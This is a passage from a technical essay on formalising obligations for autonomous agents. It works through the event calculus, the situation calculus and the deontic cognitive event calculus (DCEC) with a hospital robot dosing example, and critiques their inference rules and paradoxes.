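- Happens(*a*, *t*) ↔ (*a* = Prescribe ∧ *t* = 1) ∨ (*a* = Wipe ∧ *t* = 2) ∨ … , and so on for all six events

We also need to state that different names stand for different events, or wiping and jamming could be the same event. Now only a jam can stop the dispenser from working, and the only jam is at moment 3. So nothing clips Working between 0 and 3, and it still holds at 3. By moment 4 the dispenser has stopped working, so operating it has no effect and the patient has not had the dose at noon. This last step needs axioms for when a fluent does not hold, which Shanahan's fuller version adds as counterparts to the others.

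Programmers rarely write completions by hand. Logic programs use negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. Shanahan uses circumscription, a general method that makes chosen predicates true of as few things as possible. He applies it separately to the effects of events and to their occurrence, which prevents the reasoner from inferring an unexpected change in place of an expected one. In most of his examples, circumscription gives exactly the completions above, so an ordinary first-order prover can use the result.

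This reasoning is non-monotonic: new information can cancel an old conclusion. Suppose we learn that a nurse freed the dispenser between moments 3 and 4. The completion of Happens then has another clause, Working holds at 4, and the conclusion that the patient missed the dose no longer follows. This is compatible with classical logic because we have replaced the old completion, which ruled out any event by the nurse, instead of adding a premise to it.

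Assuming that the list of events is complete is convenient, but it can be dangerous on a ward. If a nurse gives the dose by hand and forgets to record it, the robot can prove that the patient has gone without, and might act on this proof by giving a second dose. Shanahan's fuller version allows a more cautious description in some cases, using the predicate Releases for events that leave a fluent's value open, such as spinning the cylinder of a revolver that may or may not end up unloaded. But the programmer must know in advance which events have uncertain results.

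### Obligations as fluents

An obligation also begins at some time and later ends, so we can treat it as a fluent. *Reasoning About Commitments in the Event Calculus* (2003) takes this approach to promises between software agents, with actions that create, fulfil or cancel a commitment. For the ward's rules, let Obl(Dose) be the fluent that the robot must give the dose, and similarly for Obl(Alert) and Obl(KeepQuiet). The rules become descriptions of what events do:

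- Prescribing the dose initiates Obl(Dose).
- Operating a working dispenser terminates Obl(Dose) and initiates Obl(KeepQuiet).
- Noon terminates Obl(Dose). If Obl(Dose) still holds at noon, noon also initiates Violated(Dose) and Obl(Alert).
- Alerting the doctor terminates Obl(Alert).
- Cancelling the prescription terminates Obl(Dose) without a violation.

The table gives the values at each moment, before that moment's event takes effect.

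| Moment | Event | Obl(Dose) | Obl(Alert) | Violated(Dose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | doctor prescribes | no | no | no |
| 2 | robot wipes table | yes | no | no |
| 3 | dispenser jams | yes | no | no |
| 4 | robot operates dispenser | yes | no | no |
| 5 | clock reaches noon | yes | no | no |
| 6 | robot alerts doctor | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | none | no | no | yes |

The reasoner derives the duty to alert, never derives the duty to keep quiet, and records the violation. It avoids Chisholm's contradiction because these rules allow only factual detachment. The duty to keep quiet begins only when the robot gives the dose, so an obligation to give it is not enough.

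The noon rule depends on a fluent still holding at the moment of the event that ends it. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, use the same device for a protocol in which a "cartographer" program invites "explorer" programs to bid for mapping tasks. In their sample run, an explorer wins a task at moment 8 and by moment 10 has a duty to report the result. The deadline also falls at moment 10. It ends the duty, but because the duty still holds at that moment, the deadline also triggers a sanction, which appears at moment 11.

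### Deadlines, delays and repairs

Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn, in *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, argue that ordinary fluents represent legal norms poorly for two reasons. First, Initiates makes a fluent true only after the event, but some duties begin immediately, such as the duty to remove one's shoes on entering a mosque, and others begin after a delay. Second, a fluent that already holds cannot start again. If two doctors separately prescribe the same dose, Obl(Dose) is the same as after one prescription, and we cannot tell whether a single dose discharges both orders.

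They therefore give each obligation its own trigger event with a stated delay, which may be zero, and add special events for deadlines, violations and compensation. They also distinguish obligations by what violates them. Let State(*k*) be the set of statements true at moment *k*, and let *o* be what the obligation requires.

| Type | In force | Violated if |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | at one moment *n* | *o* is not in State(*n*) |
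| Achievement | from *n* to *m* | *o* is in State(*k*) for no *k* from *n* to *m* |
| Maintenance | from *n* to *m* | *o* is missing from State(*k*) for some *k* from *n* to *m* |

The duty to give the dose is an achievement obligation, so nobody can establish a violation before noon. A single alert would immediately violate the duty to keep quiet, which is a maintenance obligation. Some achievement obligations are also "preemptive", meaning the agent can fulfil them before they come into force. If the night nurse gave the drug an hour before the doctor prescribed it, the robot must give another dose unless the duty is preemptive. Software that ignores this distinction will get some of these cases wrong.

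Hashmi and colleagues test their scheme on an Australian telecommunications code, under which a company must acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by phone, and within two working days if it comes by email. A phone complaint at time *T* triggers a punctual obligation, which is in force at *T* but not at *T* + 1. If the company does not acknowledge the complaint at *T*, the axioms yield a violation event at *T*. That event can trigger a compensating obligation, which may have its own compensation if the company violates it too. Hashmi and colleagues sketch a correctness proof for punctual obligations and describe the other proofs as similar.

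Their categories also help with the example of the dog and the warning sign, where the order of events makes no difference. We can treat "no dog" as a maintenance obligation that stays in force after a violation, and the sign as compensation. While the dog is there, the owner has a duty to remove it and a duty to put up a sign. These duties are separate fluents, so no rule combines them into the odd duty to have a sign and no dog.

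### Permission and the power to change norms

A doctor can end the robot's duty by cancelling the prescription, but a visitor who says the same words cannot, because the visitor lacks what Artikis and colleagues call institutional power. This is the standing to create or change facts within an institution by performing a recognised act. They distinguish it from physical capability and from permission. For example, anyone in a meeting can bang a mallet on the table, but this counts as closing the meeting only if the chair does it.

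In one mapping protocol, an explorer bids after the deadline. It can still send the message, but its power to bid has expired, so the bid has no effect. That protocol permits agents to perform exactly those actions they have the power to perform. Artikis and Pitt, in *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, separate power from permission in a voting procedure. The chair has the power to close a ballot as soon as it opens, but has permission to do so only after more than ten units of time. If the chair closes it early, the ballot is still closed, but the chair may face a sanction. Later in their sample run, two of the three votes favour the motion and the chair has a duty to declare it carried, but declares it lost.

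A hospital also needs to distinguish power from permission. Suppose a doctor has the power to cancel any prescription on the ward, but the hospital forbids cancellations without consulting the pharmacist. If the doctor cancels a dose without consulting the pharmacist, the doctor has broken a rule, but the robot no longer has a duty to give the dose. A program that confuses power with permission will either ignore the cancellation or overlook the violation. The hospital could instead remove the doctor's power to cancel without consultation, so that such a cancellation has no effect. This is safer if the rule exists to prevent mistakes, but it means nobody can stop a harmful dose when the pharmacist is away.

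Negation as failure can also settle whether an agent may do something the rules do not mention, such as humming. A program that treats a *prohibition* as false whenever it cannot prove it will permit the humming. The mapping protocol instead treats a *permission* as false whenever it cannot prove it. This suits a short list of formal moves, but on a whole ward it would forbid the robot to do anything the drafters forgot to allow.

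### Obligations in the situation calculus

The situation calculus, which McCarthy introduced in 1963, replaces the timeline with a tree of possible histories. *S*0 is the initial situation, and do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. This makes it natural to compare courses of action that nobody has yet taken. The usual solution to the frame problem, due to Raymond Reiter, is one "successor state axiom" for each fluent, which states everything that can make it true or false. If only a jam can break the dispenser and nothing repairs it, the axiom is:

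Working(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ Working(*s*) ∧ *a* ≠ Jam

Reiter answers questions mainly by regression, which uses these axioms to remove actions one at a time. To find out whether the dispenser works after the robot wipes the table, we replace Working(do(Wipe, *S*0)) with Working(*S*0) ∧ Wipe ≠ Jam. The question is now only about the initial situation, so an ordinary prover can answer it from the facts about *S*0.

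In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) extend this method to obligations. They add one fluent, the relation O(*s*′, *s*), instead of a fluent for each obligation. It means that situation *s*′ is acceptable from the standpoint of *s*. As in SDL, a statement is obligatory in *s* if it is true in every acceptable situation. Actions change which situations are acceptable. In their example, unlocking a door creates an obligation to get it locked, and locking it creates an obligation to notify the manager. By their regression theorem, whose proof they outline, a sentence about obligations follows from the whole theory exactly when its regressed form follows from the facts about *S*0, the axioms that distinguish names, and the basic properties of O.

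They also state a theorem that an obligation begins with an action that produces it, persists while its content remains false, and ends once an action makes its content true. This describes only what Hashmi and colleagues call achievement obligations. Under the theorem, a duty to *keep* a door locked would end as soon as someone locked the door.

The treatment of release also seems to have a fault. After the agent notifies the manager, Kalala and colleagues keep as acceptable only those situations that result from notifying the manager and in which the manager has *not* been notified. No situation meets both conditions under the ordinary axiom for notification. If no situation is acceptable, every statement is vacuously obligatory, as also happens in SDL when duties conflict.

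Earlier work by Robert Demolombe and Andreas Herzig ranked situations by how ideal they were. Kalala and colleagues drop the ranking to simplify the theory, but Hansson used such a ranking to represent contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that follow a violation. Kalala and colleagues leave violations and these obligations to future work, so their system does not yet cover the robot's missed dose. They prefer the situation calculus to the event calculus partly because it comes with GOLOG, a language for programming complex actions.

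### What current solvers can handle

Erik Mueller's discrete event calculus is easier to automate because it moves through time in whole-number steps. IBM's *Commonsense Reasoning with the Discrete Event Calculus Reasoner* (2005) describes a program that translates problems in this calculus into propositional logic and passes them to a standard solver. The program included 99 examples and could be used for prediction, planning and explanation. Many newer systems use answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy all the rules. Solvers such as clingo first replace each variable with every value it could take, so a long timeline or a wide range of measurements can exhaust memory.

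In *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP*, Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2026) avoid this by numbering only the moments when something happens and leaving the actual times and quantities to a solver for linear equations. They encoded over 30 problems, mostly standard benchmarks, and gave each run up to 300 seconds. On problems where clingo ran out of time as the range of values grew, it used up to 50 gigabytes of memory. The hybrid solvers used at most 30 megabytes, and the range of values did not affect their speed.

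One of the hybrid solvers, clingo-lpx, also handles fractions. An object falling from a height of 21 at 2 units per second reaches the ground after 10.5 seconds, so a solver limited to whole numbers never derives that it lands. An infusion pump that should stop when a syringe is empty poses the same problem.

The hybrid solvers slow down as the number of events grows, while clingo hardly does. s(CASP), an older system that also handles fractions, timed out at eight events in the same test. The new method covers only quantities that change at a constant rate. It also cannot prove that a problem is unsolvable however many steps are allowed, so the user has to set a maximum. None of the benchmark problems involves obligations, but the ward's rules above use only ordinary fluents and events, and these solvers can easily handle a morning with six events.

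### What an ordinary fluent cannot express

In Obl(Dose), "Dose" is only a name, and the event calculus has no rule for deriving one obligation from the content of another. It therefore avoids some of the problems of SDL, such as deriving a duty to mail the letter or burn it from Obl(Mail). For the same reason, it cannot detect that Obl(Alert) and Obl(KeepQuiet) conflict unless a programmer adds that fact. Artikis and colleagues leave it to the designer to ensure that no agent is both obliged and forbidden to do the same thing, and they accept that their treatment of obligation and permission may be too simple.

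Names also cannot represent the structure of a complicated duty. Suppose the robot ought to make sure every patient who has missed a dose knows whom to call. This duty contains a quantifier and a claim about what patients know. If we just name it Obl(Inform), we cannot infer what the robot ought to do for the patient in bed 4. Kalala and colleagues can place a whole formula under an obligation, but they keep SDL's definition of obligation, so Ross's puzzle arises again.

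The timeline also records only facts about the ward, but we need to know the robot's beliefs as well to predict what it will do at noon if it has not detected the jam. A fluent such as Believes(Robot, Given) has the same limits as Obl(Dose). It also has another problem, because the robot may believe something about "the patient in bed 4" without believing it about "Mrs Jones", even if they are the same person.

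## The language and rules of the deontic cognitive event calculus

A logic that treats "the patient in bed 4" and "Mrs Jones" as interchangeable inside beliefs can derive a contradiction from true premises, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show with a murder case. An investigator, *a*, knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. In fact, Moe owns the knife. Suppose we treat "knows" as an ordinary first-order predicate, K:

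1. K(*a*, Killer(owner(knife))) (premise)
2. ¬K(*a*, Killer(Moe)) (premise)
3. Moe = owner(knife) (premise)
4. K(*a*, Killer(Moe)) (from 1 and 3, by replacing one name with the other)
5. ⊥ (a contradiction, from 2 and 4)

Real investigators are often in this position, so the error must be in line 4. First-order logic lets us replace a name with another name for the same thing wherever it occurs. A context is *extensional* if this replacement never changes the truth value. "Knows that" creates an *intensional* context, where the replacement can make a true sentence false.

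The RAIR Lab, the Rensselaer group that develops DCEC, points out that belief fluents in the event calculus have the same problem. Its further claim that more complex first-order encodings of belief all seem to fail is a little too strong, since Govindarajulu and colleagues accept that a programmer can encode DCEC's whole proof system accurately in first-order logic, though the result can be slow.

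DCEC instead makes K a modal operator, which applies to a whole formula, and its prover does not replace names inside that formula. If the investigator also knows that Moe owns the knife, line 4 does follow, because we can derive it from what the investigator knows.

### From false beliefs to obligations

DCEC grew out of work on the false-belief task, which tests whether someone understands that other people can have false beliefs. In the usual version, one person puts an object in a box and leaves, and another person moves it to a different box. To pass, the test subject has to predict that the first person will look in the original box. Arkoudas and Bringsjord (2008), in *Toward Formalizing Common-Sense Psychology*, analysed this task and introduced the family of calculi to which DCEC belongs. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019), in *Learning Ex Nihilo*, count the 2009 version of that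 work as the first "cognitive calculus".

A later version, DCEC∗, had added obligations by 2013. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) reproduces its rules. DCEC∗ has a function ∗ that turns an agent *a* into *a*∗, the agent as it thinks of itself. This is useful because a robot might believe that the robot with the jammed dispenser ought to call for maintenance without realising that it is that robot.

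*Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024) gives a later specification, with inference schemata numbered IK, IB and I1 to I14. This specification still uses *a*∗ in formulas about an agent's own actions but no longer defines the function.

### Sorts and operators

Every term in DCEC has a sort, much as variables have types in many programming languages.

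| Sort | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | people and machines that act | robot |
| ActionType | a kind of action, whoever performs it | dispense |
| Event | anything that happens | the jam |
| Action | an event in which an agent performs an action type | action(robot, dispense) |
| Moment | a time | noon |
| Fluent | a fact that can change | Given |

The deontic cognitive event calculus adds agents, action types and actions to the event calculus. The other first-order symbols carry over unchanged: "happens", "holds", "initiates", "terminates", "clipped", "initially", which gives the fluents that hold at the start, and "prior", which orders moments.

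DCEC then adds the modal operators. In this table φ can be any formula.

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| P(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* perceives at *t* that φ |
| K(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* knows at *t* that φ |
| B(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* believes at *t* that φ |
| S(*a*, *b*, *t*, φ) | *a* tells *b* at *t* that φ |
| S(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* announces at *t* that φ |
| C(*t*, φ) | it is common knowledge at *t* that φ |
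| D(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* desires at *t* that φ |
| I(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* intends at *t* that φ |

The formula φ can itself contain operators. For example, B(robot, 12, K(doctor, 12, ¬holds(Given, 12))) means that at noon the robot believes the doctor knows that the patient has not had the dose.

### Reading an obligation

The operator for obligation is more restricted:

O(*a*, *t*, φ, (¬)happens(action(*a*∗, α), *t*′))

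- *a* is the agent who has the obligation.
- *t* is the moment at which the agent has it.
- φ is the condition under which it applies.
- happens(action(*a*∗, α), *t*′) is the required act, in which the agent itself performs an action of type α at *t*′.

The bracketed negation is optional. Including it represents a prohibition in DCEC, meaning that the agent ought *not* to perform the action. The printed grammar of DCEC∗ did not include this negation.

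In the ward's rules, Dose stands for happens(action(robot∗, dispense), 12), Alert stands for happens(action(robot∗, alert), 13), and Prescribed means that the doctor has prescribed the dose.

1. O(robot, 9, Prescribed, Dose)
2. O(robot, 9, Dose, ¬Alert)
3. O(robot, 9, ¬Dose, Alert)
4. ¬Dose

The statement that the robot had a duty at nine is still true after noon. A programmer can therefore define a violation as an obligation whose condition was met but whose required act did not happen. In SDL, we lost this information when we deleted the worlds in which the robot gives the dose.

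However, Dose means giving the dose *at* noon, and the ward's rule was to give it *by* noon. To express that rule, we would have to put "there is a moment *t*′ no later than noon" inside the last place of O, but the grammar allows only a single act at a single moment there. If we put the quantifier in front of O instead, the formula means that there is one particular moment at which the robot must act. We could introduce an action type called "dispense by noon", but the deadline would then be part of a name, so the event calculus could not reason about it.

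The grammar also excludes duties to bring about a state of affairs. For example, we cannot write that the robot ought to make sure every patient who has missed a dose knows whom to call, but we can write that for every such patient who does not know, the robot ought to tell the patient. That may be close enough for a ward, but the robot fulfills this duty even if it speaks too unclearly for the patient to understand.

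DCEC's developers do not always keep to this restriction. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's runaway trolley example includes a duty that two people never be dead, which puts a conjunction and quantifiers in the last place of O. Govindarajulu and colleagues also allow any formula there in a simplified fragment of DCEC.

### Permission without a permission operator

DCEC has no operator for permission. To show that the robot may alert the doctor under condition φ, we can try to establish one of two things:

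- Γ ⊢ ¬O(robot, 9, φ, ¬Alert): we can prove that there is no prohibition.
- Γ ⊬ O(robot, 9, φ, ¬Alert): we cannot prove that there is a prohibition.

DCEC has no schema for deriving ¬O, so we can prove that an action is not prohibited only if a programmer has added that fact, or something that implies it, to the background theory. Even if the robot has a duty to alert the doctor, it does not follow that the robot may do so, because DCEC lacks SDL's axiom D.

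Relying on the absence of a proof is risky because Bringsjord and colleagues stop their provers after a fixed time. If proving that an action is prohibited takes longer than that, the action looks permitted.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalise the doctrine of double effect, whose first condition is that the action is not forbidden. They express this condition as the absence of a proof, but the formula they print is Γ ⊬ ¬O(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬happens(action(*a*, α), *t*)), where σ describes the situation. This means that we cannot prove the action to be permitted, so an action that the hospital explicitly allows would fail the test. The negation before O is presumably a slip. The same paper later labels a formula of the form ¬O(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬φ) a prohibition, although it means that φ is not prohibited.

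Even with the extra negation removed, the program can miss a prohibition. Suppose the code forbids alerting the doctor if the doctor is operating, and σ is "the doctor is operating and it is after nine". No schema lets the program derive a prohibition under the longer condition from the prohibition under the shorter one, so it finds no prohibition under σ and the alert passes the test.

### The inference schemata

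DCEC includes the usual rules of first-order logic, along with modal schemata for reasoning about mental states. The table gives the most important schemata. In its last two rows, Act stands for happens(action(*a*∗, α), *t*′), and Duty stands for O(*a*, *t*, φ, χ), where χ is what the obligation requires.

| Schema | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| IK | *a* knows every formula in Γ at *t*1, and Γ ⊢ φ | *a* knows φ at *t*1 and at every later time |
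| I4 | K(*a*, *t*, φ) | φ |
| IB | *a* believes every formula in Γ at *t*1, and Γ ⊢ φ | *a* believes φ at *t*1 and at every later time |
| I1 | no premises | C(*t*, P(*a*, *t*, φ) → K(*a*, *t*, φ)) |
| I2 | no premises | C(*t*, K(*a*, *t*, φ) → B(*a*, *t*, φ)) |
| I3 | C(*t*, φ) | φ inside any number of K operators, such as K(*b*, *u*, K(*c*, *v*, φ)), if none of their times is before *t* |
| I12 | S(*s*, *h*, *t*, φ) | B(*h*, *t*, B(*s*, *t*, φ)) |
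| I13 | I(*a*, *t*, Act) | P(*a*, *t*, Act) |
| I14 | Duty, B(*a*, *t*, Duty), B(*a*, *t*, φ) | K(*a*, *t*, I(*a*, *t*, χ)) |

**Knowledge and belief.** By IK, agents know everything that follows from what they know, and they never forget it. An agent that knows the axioms of arithmetic therefore knows every theorem that follows from them. IB is the corresponding schema for belief. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that ordinary people do not reason this way and suggest that the idealisation suits organisations and strategic actors. It only partly suits a robot, because K(robot, *t*, φ) can be provable even if the robot's own prover has run out of time. By I4, whatever an agent knows is true. No schema requires beliefs to be true, so a robot can believe that it gave a dose when it did not.

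DCEC∗ had neither IK nor IB. Its weaker schemata, which remain as I5, I6 and I11, let agents apply modus ponens to what they know or believe and combine two beliefs into one. IK and IB now make these schemata redundant. There is no schema for desire, so nothing follows from a desire unless the background theory contains a premise about it.

**Perception and common knowledge.** By I1 and I2, it is common knowledge that perceiving something implies knowing it and that knowing it implies believing it. Together with I4, this means that whatever an agent perceives is true, which is a problem when modelling a robot with a faulty sensor. By I3, if φ is common knowledge, then everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on to any depth. I7 applies modus ponens to common knowledge, and I8 to I10 make some basic laws of logic common knowledge.

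Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2019), in *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*, give an example that uses most of these schemata. Robert is at a dinner party in a mansion. It is common knowledge that Robert perceives the host's display of wealth, and that anyone who makes such a display is wealthy. Let Show stand for the host's display and Wealthy for the host's being wealthy. Their prover concludes that the host believes that Robert believes that the host is wealthy. We can reconstruct a proof as follows:

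1. C(*t*, P(Robert, *t*, Show)) (premise)
2. C(*t*, Show → Wealthy) (premise, applied to the host)
3. K(host, *t*, P(Robert, *t*, Show)) (from 1, by I3)
4. K(host, *t*, K(Robert, *t*, Show → Wealthy)) (from 2, by I3)
5. K(host, *t*, K(Robert, *t*, Wealthy)) (from 3 and 4, by I1 and IK)
6. B(host, *t*, B(Robert, *t*, Wealthy)) (from 5, by I2 and IK)

The prover can also add another layer, in which Robert believes all this about the host. But the premises are stronger than the story requires. In Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's version in *Learning Ex Nihilo*, the hosts may not really be wealthy. The premises rule this out, because whatever is common knowledge is true.

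Under I12, the rule for communication, a robot that is told φ concludes only that the speaker believes φ. In Briggs's example, an operator lies about the colour of a tower of cans so that the robot will knock it down. With I12 alone, the robot would not accept the false colour, but it would wrongly conclude that the operator believed the claim.

**Intention and obligation.** Under schema I13, an agent that intends an action perceives that action as happening. Under I14, if an agent has an obligation, believes it does, and believes the obligation's condition is met, then it knows that it intends to do what the obligation requires. The condition need not actually hold. Together, the two schemata make it possible to infer that an agent acts on an obligation it believes it has.

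### Meaning without possible worlds

Logicians usually explain knowledge with possible worlds, just as SDL explains obligation. On that account, you know something if it is true in every world you cannot rule out. DCEC instead uses *proof-theoretic semantics*, in which the rules for using an operator in proofs give its meaning. For example, two rules give the meaning of "and". If we have proved A and have proved B, we can infer "A and B", and from "A and B" we can infer either one.

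RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* describes how to build such a system. The builder starts with a logic that has a language, inference schemata and a semantics, then adds operators for mental states and a way to express that one formula is provable from others. Next, the builder removes the semantics, moving any parts worth keeping into the inference schemata, and then adds schemata for the new operators.

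Bringsjord and Govindarajulu do this partly because they consider possible worlds an unrealistic account of how people think. They also hold that knowledge is justified true belief, and a set of worlds does not contain anyone's justification. In *Learning Ex Nihilo*, they add that cognitive calculi can express more than standard possible-worlds semantics can handle. The talk on semantics includes the more general argument that we have to understand inference before we can use the usual definition of "if φ then ψ", which is that *if* φ is true, *then* ψ is true. This suggests that inference comes first in some sense, but the argument would apply equally to truth tables, which few logicians want to give up.

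The oldest reason is a proof that Bringsjord published in 1985, which is supposed to show that possible worlds are mathematically impossible. It targets the idea that a world is a set of propositions that contains, for every proposition, either it or its negation. Grim's *On Sets and Worlds* describes a similar argument, which relies on Georg Cantor's theorem that any set has more subsets than members. For any given proposition, and for each subset of the world, there is a separate proposition that the given one belongs to that subset. The world must contain each of these propositions or its negation, so it has at least as many members as subsets, which contradicts the theorem.

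Christopher Menzel replied in *On Set Theoretic Possible Worlds* (1986) that the definition can be kept, but only if we abandon the axiom that every set has a set of all its subsets. According to *Possible Worlds and Paradoxes*, Menzel later found a related paradox that does not need this axiom, though it showed only that no *actual* world of this kind exists.

Even if the 1985 proof succeeds, it is a weak objection to using possible-worlds semantics for a robot. The model of the hospital case has four worlds, one for each combination of two facts, and those worlds don't have to settle every proposition. *Seeing is Believing* uses dynamic epistemic logic, which is based on possible worlds, to formalise false-belief tasks like the ones the DCEC project began with. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also say in their talk that they do not mind using possible worlds for necessity and possibility.

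One difficulty for proof-theoretic semantics is that a set of inference rules does not automatically give an operator a coherent meaning. In 1960, Arthur Prior showed this by inventing a connective called "tonk", which has two rules: from *p* we may infer "*p* tonk *q*", and from "*p* tonk *q*" we may infer *q*. Together, these rules would let us prove anything from anything. The usual response is to require some balance between the rules for introducing an operator and the rules for eliminating it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that DCEC allows any new construct with "appropriate inference schemata", but they do not give a test for which schemata are appropriate.

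DCEC's obligation operator does not obviously pass such a test. I14 lets us draw a conclusion from an obligation, but no schema specifies when to infer one. If the rules fully determine the operator's meaning, we could read O as "*a* has orders to" instead of "*a* ought to". A soldier who has orders, believes they exist and forms the matching intention fits I14 just as well, so the rules don't distinguish a duty from an order, even an order to commit a crime.

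It is also harder to show that a conclusion does *not* follow, because we have to show that no sequence of rules leads to it. With possible worlds, it would be enough to find one model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Bringsjord and colleagues treat the soundness and completeness of DCEC as beyond the scope of the 2024 specification.

The talk on semantics defines truth for a small fragment of the calculus with propositional logic and belief. Each *structure* contains a set of propositional formulas and assigns another structure to each agent. A propositional formula is true in a structure if we can prove it from that structure's set, and B(*a*, φ) is true if φ is true in the structure for *a*. If the main structure's set contains ¬Given and the set in the robot's structure contains Given, the robot falsely believes Given.

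But the clause for "or" causes a problem, because moving the brackets in a formula can change whether it is true. Under this clause, an "or" formula that mentions belief is true if at least one of its sides is true. Suppose we can prove that the robot or the nurse has the key, but not which one, and the robot does not believe that it is raining. Then "(the robot has the key or the nurse has the key) or the robot believes that it is raining" is true, but "the robot has the key or (the nurse has the key or the robot believes that it is raining)" is false.

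For obligation, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord offer what they call a "sort of" solution, which defines O in terms of the other operators:

O(*a*, φ, ψ) ≡ (B(*a*, φ) → K(*a*, I(*a*, ψ)))

So *a* ought to do ψ given φ exactly when, if *a* believes φ, *a* knows that it intends ψ. This cannot be right if → is the ordinary conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. A robot that does not believe there is a fire would have two duties in case of fire, one to lock all the doors and one to leave them open. Someone who knowingly intends to steal would have an obligation to steal. And a robot that believes φ but does not intend ψ would have no duty to do ψ given φ.

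### Testing DCEC on the standard paradoxes

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that the conditional form of O blocks the standard list of contradictions in deontic logic "and beyond", but they do not work through any of them. We can do so using the derivations that cause problems in SDL.

I14 is the only schema with O among its premises, and it yields an intention rather than another obligation. We therefore cannot infer one duty from another unless the background theory contains extra premises. Under the other schemata, the ward's three rules behave like unrelated propositional letters, so they are consistent with ¬Dose, and none of these four sentences follows from the others. This holds as long as the theory does not describe what the robot believes. If the robot believes it has a duty to give the dose, I14 applies, and the resulting act can contradict ¬Dose.

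The other puzzles fail to arise for similar reasons, but some useful inferences disappear along with them.

| Puzzle | What DCEC lacks | Useful inference that also fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mail the letter or burn it | inheritance, and "or" in the last place of O | a duty to give morphine implies a duty to give a painkiller |
| Gentle murder | inheritance and factual detachment | a ban on killing implies a ban on killing gently |
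| The missed dose | both forms of detachment, and axiom D | the robot has missed the dose, so it now has an unconditional duty to alert the doctor |
| Conflicting duties | axioms D and K | a code that requires and forbids the same act is inconsistent |

Lennart Åqvist published a puzzle in 1967 that is especially relevant to a logic that combines knowledge with obligation. Suppose a night guard ought to know that there is a fire. Whatever someone knows is true, so by inheritance there ought to be a fire. DCEC avoids this conclusion because it has no inheritance and because the last place of O takes only actions, and knowing something is not an action. That restriction to actions also prevents DCEC from expressing the guard's original duty, though it can express related duties such as checking the smoke alarms every hour.

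The most dangerous gap in the table is that DCEC has no rule extending a ban on killing to killing gently, even when the background theory states that killing gently is killing. If a robot's code forbids killing but the robot treats everything without a provable prohibition as permitted, it may kill gently. The programmer can prevent this with an axiom that if the code forbids one type of action, it also forbids every more specific type. That restores part of inheritance, but someone has to decide which types count as more specific.

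The conditional form of O helps with the gentle murder and the missed dose. Hansson's conditional operator also keeps these cases consistent, even though it allows inheritance when the condition stays the same. But with that kind of inheritance, a duty to mail the letter under some condition would still imply a duty, under the same condition, to mail it or burn it. DCEC avoids this result because it has so few rules for O and allows so little in O's last argument place.

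DCEC∗ had one more rule, R15, which can easily produce unwarranted obligations. It allows the condition of an obligation to be replaced with any equivalent condition. Suppose the robot has missed the dose and there is no fire. "The robot gives the dose" and "there is a fire" are then both false, so in ordinary logic they are equivalent. The ward's second rule is that if the robot gives the dose, it ought not to alert the doctor. R15 then implies that if there is a fire, the robot ought not to alert the doctor.

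R15 would be harmless if it applied only when logic alone proves the equivalence, but the printed rule has no such restriction. Both the 2017 and 2024 versions of DCEC omit R15, so a prohibition that applies when "the patient is asleep and the doctor is operating" no longer provably applies when "the doctor is operating and the patient is asleep".

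## From a believed duty to an intention and an act

When an agent has a duty and believes it has that duty, I14 derives an intention that the agent knows about. The other printed schemata then derive the act from the intention, so the calculus can prove that an agent did its duty without any record of what the agent did.

### The hospital robot at nine o'clock

The ward's first rule gives the robot a duty at nine to give the dose at noon if the doctor has prescribed it. Suppose the robot believes the rule and that the doctor has prescribed the dose. As before, Dose stands for happens(action(robot∗, dispense), 12).

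1. O(robot, 9, Prescribed, Dose) (premise)
2. B(robot, 9, O(robot, 9, Prescribed, Dose)) (premise)
3. B(robot, 9, Prescribed) (premise)
4. K(robot, 9, I(robot, 9, Dose)) (from 1, 2 and 3, by I14)
5. I(robot, 9, Dose) (from 4, by I4, since whatever an agent knows is true)

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use this kind of derivation in their trolley simulation. The agent knows what situation it is in, has a duty to save two people on the track and believes that it has this duty, so it intends to save them. They give the agent the duty as a premise, although they would prefer the agent to derive the duty from something more basic.

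The robot only has to believe that the doctor has prescribed the dose, so it still forms the intention if it has misread the chart, which is realistic. Line 1 is harder to justify, because it becomes false if the hospital withdraws the rule without telling the robot. I14 then no longer yields an intention, even though the robot's beliefs are the same. An agent's intentions should presumably depend on what it believes, not on changes it doesn't know about.

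I14 also requires the duty and both beliefs to have the same time. This is a problem for the third rule, O(robot, 9, ¬Dose, Alert), which is supposed to make the robot alert the doctor after a missed dose. At nine the robot does not yet believe that it will miss the dose. At half past twelve it does, but the duty is still dated nine, and no schema gives it a later date. The programmer can solve this by stating the rule for every moment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do something similar in a 2015 chapter, where they put "for all moments *t*" in front of a duty to look after a patient. But the first rule must not apply after noon. Otherwise, a robot that learned of the prescription at half past twelve would intend to give the dose at noon, and the steps below would prove that it had.

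### From the intention to the act

The following derivation uses only rules from Bringsjord and colleagues' 2024 specification, but it is not one of their examples.

6. P(robot, 9, Dose) (from 5, by I13)
7. C(9, P(robot, 9, Dose) → K(robot, 9, Dose)) (by I1)
8. K(robot, 9, P(robot, 9, Dose) → K(robot, 9, Dose)) (from 7, by I3)
9. P(robot, 9, Dose) → K(robot, 9, Dose) (from 8, by I4)
10. K(robot, 9, Dose) (from 6 and 9, by modus ponens)
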